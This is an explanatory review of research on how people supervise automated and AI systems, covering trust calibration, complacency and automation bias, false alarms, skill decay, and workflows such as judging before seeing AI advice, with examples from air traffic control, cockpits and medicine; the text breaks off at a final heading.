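People who supervise an automated system have to decide how often to check its output. Checking everything can take as long as doing the work by hand, but skipping checks lets mistakes through. How much people check depends partly on how much they trust the system, but they can distrust it and still miss its mistakes.

### How trust forms

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is an action. It usually accompanies trust, but a controller with six aircraft to turn may act on a suggestion they only half trust because they have no time to check it.

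According to Lee and See, trust can rest on a system's performance, process or purpose. An air traffic controller whose software predicts conflicts can judge its performance by how often past warnings were right. The controller may also understand its process, knowing that the software projects each aircraft along its cleared route and so can't foresee a pilot's mistake. Its purpose is what the designers wanted it to do, perhaps to warn early even if many warnings are false. A controller who knows only how accurate past warnings were will struggle to predict how the software will behave in unfamiliar traffic.

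Trust also affects what people learn about a system. Someone who switches off a faulty system no longer sees it succeed, so their distrust can last long after the manufacturer has fixed the fault.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand, not just its average reliability. Suppose the software is right about 99 per cent of aircraft in level flight and 63 per cent of those climbing or descending. If three quarters of cases involve level flight, it is right 90 per cent of the time overall. A controller who trusts it at 90 per cent everywhere will check level aircraft more than necessary and climbing or descending aircraft far too little.

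People find this kind of matching difficult even in simple tasks. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to pick out faulty products from pictures of bars of different lengths. They set the difficulty so that an unaided person would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Half the students then worked with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, and half with one that was right 70 per cent.

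Students with the better aid relied on it too little, and had about as much confidence in their own judgement as trust in the aid. Students with the worse aid also used its advice, although they would have been expected to ignore it. When students learned after each decision whether they had been right, those with the better aid relied on it more and became more accurate. The same feedback did not reduce reliance on the worse aid.

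### Complacency, automation bias and disuse

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A controller who stops checking the conflict software against the radar is complacent if the software is wrong often enough to justify the check, even on a day when it makes no mistakes.

Automation bias appears in a person's decisions. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, even though the engine's temperature is normal. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a controller might overlook two converging aircraft because the conflict-detection software is using an outdated clearance and gives no alert.

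Disuse means ignoring or switching off a system that would have helped. In 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill short of the runway at Guam, killing more than 220 people. The airport's radar had software to warn controllers about aircraft flying too low, but the FAA had restricted its coverage to stop nuisance alerts, and the software gave no warning on this approach. American investigators listed the restriction as a contributing factor.

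### How attention moves away

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and most automation bias both arise from how people divide their attention. For example, an air traffic controller who watches for conflicts, talks to pilots and agrees handovers with neighbouring sectors might be given software that detects conflicts. At first the controller compares each prediction with the radar. The predictions keep turning out right, so checking them seems to achieve nothing, while time spent on the radio visibly helps.

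The controller therefore checks a little less. Nothing bad happens, which makes it easier to check less again. Eventually the software misses a conflict while the controller is busy with a handover, and nobody notices it in time.

If this account is right, people should monitor well when they have nothing else to do, and badly when they are busy and the system has given them little reason to worry. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had already tested this in 1993. In their flight simulation, 24 participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel while software watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the software failed to correct a fault, and the participant had to notice and fix it.

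The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 88 or 56 per cent, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for the others. Participants caught 82 per cent of the software's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant. In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, participants caught nearly all the failures.

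The effect of competing tasks fits the attentional account well. The effect of the software's record is harder to explain, because people also monitored poorly when the software failed at a constant rate of 44 per cent, which gave them little reason to trust it. Later experiments by Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2007), however, found worse monitoring with more reliable systems. A predictable system may reduce checking even when it isn't very reliable, perhaps because people settle into a routine.

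### Following wrong advice in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) studied both kinds of automation bias in 80 students. All of them had gauges that were always correct, and half also had an aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The aid failed to flag six events that required a response and gave wrong instructions for another six.

Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the events that the aid missed, while students with it responded to only 59 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges in front of them contradicted it.

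Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues also tested 25 airline pilots in a more realistic simulator (1998). The pilots missed about half of the failures that the automation did not announce. During one flight, a false message reported an engine fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. The pilots shut the engine down, although they had said beforehand that a fire message alone would not be enough. Two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire, when there had been none.

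Shutting down the engine may be sensible even if the probability of fire is fairly small, because an airliner can fly with one engine out, whereas an engine fire can destroy it. The false memory is harder to defend, because a pilot who remembers evidence that never existed can't learn from the mistake and may mislead investigators.

### Looking without seeing

People can miss a wrong answer for reasons other than failing to check it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, the student had to diagnose the fault and order the right repair while doing two other small tasks. Three groups of 14 each used a different version of an aid that diagnosed faults. The first version only gave the diagnosis, the second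 also listed what to do, and the third carried out the actions once the student approved. A fourth group worked without an aid.

The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the manual group, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The aid's level of automation had no clear effect on this error, though groups of 14 are too small to rule one out.

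The software recorded which readings each student opened. Only seven of the 18 had skipped a reading needed to check the diagnosis. The other 11 had opened all the necessary readings and still accepted the wrong answer. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than usual, as expected of people who have noticed a contradiction. Those who missed it spent no longer than on earlier faults.

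Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students to find out why. This time they stopped the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of these had not checked everything, and four had opened the right readings but could not correctly recall them. Three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low. Only one knew about all the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway.

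A record of mouse clicks or a signature on a checklist can show that someone completed the steps of a check without showing that they took in the result. This is awkward for organisations that use such records as proof of human oversight.

### Experts and two-person crews

Professionals also make these errors. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001), in which pilots used aids that diagnosed ice on the wings or tail. The pilots made better decisions with an aid than without one when its information was correct, but worse decisions when it was incorrect, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid. Incorrect information did more harm when the aid also recommended what to do.

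Studies in medicine have found similar results. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease care, cites a study of wrong computer readings of heart traces. Clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses.

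Expertise helps a person interpret a reading, but it doesn't let them attend to everything at once. An experienced pilot has also seen far more correct warnings than a student has, and airlines train pilots to respond to some warnings quickly.

A second person adds little protection against automation bias unless that person looks at the evidence independently. In a 2000 experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues found that two-person crews missed problems the automation had not announced, and followed its wrong instructions, as often as individuals did. Mosier's later work with airline crews found no clear advantage for pairs either. Both people usually look at the same display, and each may assume that the other is checking. The same limit applies to the several reviewers of SMART's recommendations.

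### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Even someone who checks at the ideal rate will be looking elsewhere when some failures occur.

A simple model shows what the ideal rate depends on. Suppose that each check costs c, that faults start at a rate of λ an hour, and that each hour in which a fault goes unnoticed costs h. Someone who checks every T hours pays c/T an hour for checking. A fault starts, on average, halfway between two checks and so lasts T/2 hours, which adds λhT/2 an hour. The total,

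c/T + λhT/2,

is lowest when T = √(2c / λh). If faults become a hundred times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. Someone who rightly checked an old system every half hour should check its replacement every five hours.

The model covers faults that persist until someone finds them, such as a sensor that has drifted, whereas a missed conflict between aircraft can't be caught later. For a single piece of advice, checking is worthwhile when pL > c, where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from following wrong advice, and c is the effort of checking. When the loss is a midair collision, a check that takes seconds can be worthwhile even for very reliable software.

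The students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment seem to have been partly sensible in how they saved effort. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, while still opening about 94 per cent of those needed to confirm a diagnosis. However, a sensible wish to save effort doesn't explain why some students opened every necessary reading but failed to absorb the information.

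### Weaker bias among some experts

Many of the most striking findings of automation bias come from participants who had little reason to care about the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked for reasons why studies of this bias disagree. Several studies that found it used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Others gave experts a task unlike their real work. Among studies in which experts did a task from their own job, three found much weaker bias and four found none.

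That pattern suggests that motivation matters, but the studies Ziadeh and Knoche compared also differed in their tasks and systems. Many of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present. The pilots who shut down an engine and the clinicians who misread heart traces were also working on familiar tasks, so expertise in a task does not guarantee that people will avoid bias.

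*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

When AI advised them on the easier pictures, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. These are percentages of all such trials, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

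Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right compared with 52 per cent for the public. The public's score is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should deal with some of this, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

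The two groups apparently rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials. However, this comparison seems to include trials where the participant had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, because it covers about as many trials as there were easier pictures with AI advice. The true rate is probably much lower.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Members of the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Calibrated trust requires adjusting to evidence about testing, but here the descriptions did not indicate how reliable the advice was, because the researchers had randomised whether it was correct.

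### When alarms are usually false

Too many false alarms can produce the opposite problem. Designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest sign of trouble, because a missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary alert. When emergencies are rare, most of these alerts are false, as the base-rate arithmetic for flight data showed. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms, where there is no emergency, from nuisance alarms, which annoy operators because they ignore the context. A low-altitude alert during a normal landing would be a nuisance alarm.

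In laboratory studies, people often respond to alarms at about the rate at which the alarms are true. James Bliss and colleagues reported this habit, called probability matching, in 1995. Suppose that 20 alarms in 100 are true and an operator responds to 20 without knowing which are true. On average, the operator will respond to only four of the true ones. Responding to all 100 would catch every emergency but waste 80 responses. To catch more true alarms without responding to more false ones, the operator needs some other source of information about which alarms are true.

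The evidence is mixed even in simulators. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving studies in which more false alarms made people less likely to respond, and others in which the false-alarm rate made little difference. In its own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

Field data on air traffic controllers offer little support for the "cry wolf" effect. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined about 500 conflict alerts from five American control centres and found that nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and many had begun to resolve the conflict before the alert sounded.

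Controllers can do this because they are watching the same aircraft on radar. Nurses often hear a monitor from another room and have to walk over to check whether it is right. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had heard more unhelpful alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, and nurses with many alarms may also have been busier. Still, the two findings suggest that false alarms do most harm when the operator has no quick way to check them.

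This may change if controllers hand more work to automation. A controller who no longer follows each aircraft would be more like the nurse in the corridor, and the reassuring data from 2009 would be a poor guide.

### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. People who guide aircraft themselves build this awareness as they work, but those who only monitor the automation have to make a separate effort to maintain it. They need it most when they have to take back control.

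In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge warns about operators who take over with little recent practice and criticises how designers divide the work. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with whatever they could not work out how to automate. They also ask people to monitor a machine that replaced them because it does the job better. Even a motivated person struggles to watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

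Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they learned by running it manually. Their successors won't have that experience, so an organisation can judge its system safe for years while the operators whose skills make it safe are retiring.

Manual work has dangers too. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* points out that flying by hand demands constant attention, and that the resulting fatigue was a threat on long flights. Autopilots improved safety partly by reducing this fatigue. The practical problem is therefore to identify which skills people lose and how much practice would preserve them.

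### Which skills fade

Manzey and colleagues found a small, specific loss of manual skill when all groups went back to manual control after working with the aids. Students in every group had become faster at diagnosing faults. However, those whose aid had also carried out the actions were slightly worse at keeping oxygen within limits than at the start, while the other aided groups had improved. Students seem to have kept the skill they continued to practise but failed to develop the one the aid had taken over. The session lasted a few hours, so it can't show what happens over years.

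Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots with years of experience with automation to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automatic help. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map and recognising a failed instrument. Simulator checks that test only whether a pilot can hold a heading would not reveal these problems.

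The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

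A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter for patients, but the study doesn't show that AI caused it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the study compared different patients before and after. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months.

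Another figure from the study supports this caution. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in about 25 per cent of examinations, which was also below the rate before its introduction. AI assistance usually raises detection, so something else, such as the mix of patients or the workload, had probably changed too.

Even if AI did cause the fall, doctors may have been searching less actively rather than losing the ability to search. If so, detection should recover soon after they stop using the software. Researchers could test this by having some doctors work without it for a few weeks and comparing them with doctors who keep using it.

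Evidence from control rooms is thinner. Cindy Hendrikse, who used to work in air traffic services in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in several countries for a doctorate. In allAfrica, Hendrikse reports complacency, over-reliance and declining manual skills, along with extra work when automation failed. Participants said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none knew how their own organisations were already using it. The article doesn't give the number of participants, and the survey measured what they believed about their skills rather than how well they performed.

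Hendrikse also mentions a 69 per cent rise in South African general aviation accidents in 2021–22. The rise is weak evidence about automation because the comparison year fell during the pandemic, when people flew less.

### How controllers learn what to trust

In *Trustworthy AI* (2025), Rob Procter and Mark Rouncefield studied trust in controllers' everyday work. They observed two British operations rooms and simulator training, and held discussions with 12 controllers. They describe trust as having "contours", meaning that controllers trust the same tool more in some situations than in others.

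One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts", and that controllers had to become good at weeding these out. Another considered 90 per cent of what a tool did "spot on", but had learned where to be careful after being caught out. They were making roughly the distinction between level and climbing aircraft that an average reliability figure hides.

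Controllers build some of this knowledge in their watches, groups that share a shift pattern, by swapping tips about what a tool does badly. Watches differ in how they use the same equipment. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter and Rouncefield add that controllers compare one tool with another when in doubt and draw on what they know about how each works. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone.

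Trust between people follows a similar pattern. A controller may leave more unsaid with a familiar, experienced colleague and take shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster, but is more formal and explicit with someone newly qualified. Qualification provides a minimum level of trust, which controllers adjust as they work together.

These studies explain how calibrated trust could develop without anyone calculating a probability. They can't show how accurate that trust is, because the researchers did not count how often controllers dismissed a real conflict or accepted a wrong prediction. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study also opened the right readings and would presumably have said that they checked. A useful next study would compare controllers' beliefs about each tool's weaknesses with its recorded errors.

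Learning through experience also depends on a tool behaving consistently. If a supplier replaces the tool's model, some of what a watch has learned may suddenly be wrong, and controllers won't know which parts. An organisation can help by telling them what has changed and letting them try the new version on recorded traffic first.

### What training can change

Telling people that a system makes mistakes isn't enough to stop them from accepting its errors. Manzey and colleagues warned all their students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check its diagnoses, yet many still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

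Experiencing a failure works better. In the second experiment, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. The size of the benefit is uncertain because only 11 students made the error. It made no clear difference whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses in between.

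The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Trust dropped sharply among the students who saw the failure, then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but these students still opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent among the others. A questionnaire about trust would not have detected this lasting effect. Trainers may be able to teach people to check without making them distrust a useful system.

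Other training has had more limited effects. In the 2000 experiment on crews, teaching students about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, plausibly because people can check a wrong instruction but get no cue when the automation is silent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

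Simulator sessions can include silent failures as well as wrong advice, and place them at busy moments, when people are most likely to miss them. Trainers should also vary the failures, since people who have seen only one kind may learn to look only for that kind. Nobody has shown how long the benefit lasts in a real job, where a good system may go months without an obvious mistake. Airport security deals with similar gaps by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags, so screeners regularly have something to find, and they learn at once whether they found it.

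People must practise manual skills to keep them. British air traffic controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for a sector. Procter and Rouncefield note that this requirement creates a difficulty if an AI system guides the aircraft and the controller only supervises. They suggest rotating roles and continuing hands-on work. A regulator would have to decide whether hours of supervision count towards the 14, and Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that they should not count in full.

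## The order of judgement and what the operator is shown

To stop people from accepting an AI system's mistakes, an organisation can train them, and it can also change when and how they see the system's answer. For example, a safety analyst assessing a new hangar beside a runway could start from a list of hazards drafted by a language model, or write a list first and then ask the model what is missing. An analyst who starts from the model's draft may never think of hazards it left out. Psychologists call this influence of a first answer "anchoring".

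### Four ways to share a safety analysis

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, uses a mathematical model to compare four workflows. Quality, Q, is the share of real hazards that the finished analysis contains. A person working alone finds a share q_h of these hazards and the AI alone finds a share q_AI, set at 0.85 and 0.65 in the worked example.

In review-only work, the AI drafts the analysis and people check it. Siddique assumes that reviewers keep every real hazard in the draft, but that four effects limit how many missing ones they add:

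- The draft narrows what reviewers think about, leaving a share α = 0.8 of the possible hazards.
- Checking the draft uses up most of their effort, leaving a share β = 0.3 to look for other hazards.
- They doubt findings that the AI did not list, and keep a share η = 0.7 of them.
- Managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule, leaving a share γ = 0.6 of the time.

With k reviewers, the formula is

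Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × [1 − (1 − αβηγq_h)^k].

A single reviewer finds 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 9 per cent, of the hazards the AI missed. Q is therefore 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or about 68 per cent, although the same reviewer would have found 85 per cent without the AI.

In independent work, k people and the AI each analyse the system without seeing the others' results, and a lead analyst combines them:

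Q = 1 − ρs − (1 − ρ)(1 − q_h)^k(1 − q_AI).

Here ρ = 0.3 is the share of hazards that the people and the AI either all find or all miss, and s = 0.4 is the share of those hazards that they all miss. Each person and the AI find or miss the remaining hazards independently of one another. With three analysts, Q is 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35, or about 88 per cent.

In clerical work, people do all the analysis and the AI only formats it, fills in templates and checks references to standards:

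Q = q_h(1 − εδ).

The risk is that a seemingly clerical task turns out to affect the analysis. Siddique gives this a probability ε of 0.03 and assumes that it would affect half of the hazards (δ = 0.5). With these values, Q is about 84 per cent.

In human-first work, a person drafts the analysis and the AI looks for gaps:

Q = q_h + (1 − q_h) × a × (1 − r) × q_AI.

The person accepts a share a = 0.7 of the AI's valid suggestions, and the person's draft narrows the AI's search by r = 0.3. Q is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 90 per cent.

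### Testing the model

Siddique chose these values as illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Some are doubtful. For example, setting β at 0.3 implies that someone who can spare 30 per cent of the effort finds 30 per cent as many hazards, but people usually find the obvious ones first. The model also ignores false hazards, which take time to investigate.

One printed result is wrong. Siddique says that review-only work stops doing harm once the AI finds 74 per cent of hazards. Setting Q equal to q_h for one reviewer gives

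q_AI = q_h(1 − αβηγ) / (1 − αβηγq_h),

which is about 0.84. The AI has to be nearly as good as the person because the reviewer adds so little. An organisation that used the printed figure might approve a system that found 78 per cent of hazards, and so make its analyses worse.

The comparison between 68 and 88 per cent is also unfair because it sets one reviewer against three analysts. With one analyst, the formula for independent work gives about 84 per cent, slightly below the 85 per cent that the person finds alone. This can't be right if the analyst has the usual amount of time, since the combined analysis includes everything the analyst found. The formula adds shared blind spots on top of the person's ordinary misses, so it gives only 77.5 per cent for a person with no AI. If it is adjusted so that the person alone finds 85 per cent and the AI alone 65 per cent, the pair finds about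 87 per cent. With three analysts, the AI adds only about 0.15 percentage points under the original formula.

Even with equal staffing, people who only review an AI draft would find fewer hazards than people who analyse independently. Three reviewers would find 73 per cent of hazards, compared with 88 per cent for three independent analysts.

Applying the same time pressure to every way of working matters more. Siddique says that shorter schedules also affect independent and human-first work, but leaves this out of the calculations. If managers cut the time for a human-first analysis as severely as in the review-only example, the person finds only 51 per cent of hazards in their draft. The AI's suggestions raise this to 67 per cent, slightly below the review-only figure.

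The model therefore shows why a second analysis helps when its author hasn't seen the first, but it doesn't establish that human-first work is better than independent work, or that either is safe on a short schedule. With Siddique's accuracy figures, the model also implies that in review-only work a reviewer has to keep at least two thirds of their normal ability to find what the AI missed, or the organisation would do better without the AI. An organisation can measure this by removing known hazards from a draft and comparing how many of them reviewers restore with how many unaided analysts find.

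According to *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Omissions were harder to catch because the reviewer had to notice what was absent. A clinician can usually compare the note with their memory of the conversation, but an analyst checking a list of hazards has no such memory to use.

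### Judging before seeing the advice

Both independent and human-first work require people to reach a judgement before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this alongside two other cognitive forcing functions, which are design features meant to make people think. Some participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these features to checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" in medicine and aviation.

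The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and an explanation followed it 64 per cent of the time. With the forcing functions, people followed it 48 per cent of the time, and the share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent. People without any AI got 49 per cent of these questions right, so wrong advice made people much less accurate even with the forcing functions.

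Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57 per cent with the forcing functions and 56 per cent without. Judging from the figures, people also rejected more good advice, so their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. If these effects were the same at other AI error rates, forcing functions would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. An organisation might still want them with a more accurate AI if following wrong advice could be catastrophic.

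Participants found the forcing functions more complex to use. Those who liked and trusted the AI less also tended to do better when it was wrong, so a popular design isn't necessarily safe. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of the order of judgement on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The first group reported 71 per cent of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 65 per cent for the second. For findings that needed urgent care, the gap was only two percentage points.

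Accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at 91 and 90 per cent, because seeing the AI's results early made people agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first took no clear extra time, but it made people reluctant to change their minds. When their provisional diagnosis differed from the AI's, they changed it only 5 per cent of the time, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

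The X-ray study also allows a rough check of Siddique's assumptions. Where the AI had flagged nothing, radiologists who saw its results from the start still reported a finding 7 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for those who judged first. If reviewers of a hazard analysis kept the same proportion of their ability to find what the AI missed, review-only work in Siddique's example would find about 91 per cent of hazards instead of 68 per cent. However, some of the radiologists' additional findings were wrong. Their form also listed all 33 possible findings, which reminded them to consider what the AI had not flagged, whereas an analyst starting from a blank page has no such reminder. Giving reviewers a standard list of hazard types to work through may be an easy way to reduce anchoring.

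Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a customised version of GPT-4 before or after assessing a case themselves. Doctors who used it from the start scored 85 per cent. Those who worked alone first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's answer and 82 per cent afterwards. The difference between the final scores, 85 and 82 per cent, could easily be due to chance. Working alone first added about a minute to a case of ten or eleven minutes, though this was not statistically significant either.

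These doctors changed their minds more readily than the radiologists. After they saw the AI's answer, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The system had summarised where their assessment and the AI's agreed and disagreed, which may have helped, but the doctors' and radiologists' tasks were too different to be sure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate and their confidence before seeing an AI's answer, but leaves open whether this prevents harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first view. The experiments suggest that it can do both. Recording the estimate also lets an organisation check later whether the AI's advice improved people's decisions or made them worse.

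Anchoring can also affect the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced its analysis anyway. Software can prevent this by withholding the person's answer until the model has produced its own.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a stricter form of independence for decisions between two answers. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

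Berger and colleagues used records of more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, bowel growths and fake videos. They simulated the procedure's decisions by combining people's unaided judgements. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person disagreed. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it in 34 per cent of these cases, whereas a second person independently reached the right answer in 71 per cent. The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong. People who saw bad advice that contradicted their own correct answer rejected it 80 per cent of the time, but the second person overruled the AI in 47 per cent of such cases, probably because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. The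 procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

This accuracy took extra staff time, because the procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the benefit presumably came from having another human opinion. When the person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody checks the case again. A majority vote may be the wrong way to settle disagreements in safety work. If missing a hazard is much worse than investigating a false alarm, the organisation should investigate whenever either the person or the AI flags a hazard.

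### Helping pilots choose an airport

All of these experiments gave people a finished answer to accept or reject, but a system can instead help them work towards one. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), eight professional pilots discussed two prototypes for choosing a diversion airport. One, much like HAIKU's COMBI, ranked the surrounding airports and recommended up to three. The other recommended nothing, but pointed out possible problems at each airport throughout the flight.

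The pilots said they prepare for a diversion long before they need one, by following the weather and always having a plan B. They said they wouldn't trust an AI system blindly, but they didn't want to have to decide each time whether its recommendation was right, because that would add work in an emergency.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, then compared the two approaches in a flight simulator study with 32 airline pilots. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet tool, all of which listed the surrounding airports with their weather, runways, flight times and the fuel that would remain. The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, but it had so many inputs that pilots could not easily tell why it scored one airport above another.

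The pilots dealt with an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic and the closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. In the Hamburg scenario, the tool favoured nearby Hanover. It did not account for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert there and fill the airport. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool used only the information in its table.

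| What the tool showed | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations in the emergency | 6 of 8 |
| Hints throughout the flight, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Hints in normal flight, recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations clearly did harm here compared with the plain table. The evidence that hints are safer than recommendations is much weaker. If the two were equally good, a gap of two or more pilots in favour of hints would occur by chance about 30 per cent of the time.

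Hints can also mislead. The tool marked the slightly wet runway at Berlin in red. Pilots with the plain table hardly mentioned it, but several of the others found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe. The veterinary radiologists responded similarly to a display that flagged any finding to which the AI gave at least 60 per cent confidence. Those who saw the results from the start reported 20 per cent of findings just below this threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was almost the same. The threshold for a warning can therefore affect the decision, and the people who will use the display should help to set it.

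Recommendations did not save time compared with hints. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided about one and a half to two minutes faster than those with the plain table. In the medical emergency, pilots who had used hints during normal flight and then received a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster on average than those who received only a recommendation, though the statistical evidence was weak. Many of the pilots who had used hints had already picked Casablanca as their plan B, so the recommendation confirmed their choice, while pilots without a plan had to check it from scratch.

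The tool's greatest benefit may have been putting so much information in one place, which has little to do with AI. Thirty of the 32 pilots valued this. All of them accepted the hints, but 11 rejected the recommendations or found them unhelpful. Some suggested showing a recommendation only after the pilot had made a choice. One compared this with a captain who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own, so that the first officer doesn't simply agree. The simulator had only one pilot at a time, so the study couldn't show whether a real first officer would have thought of the traffic in Hanover.

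### When an explanation helps

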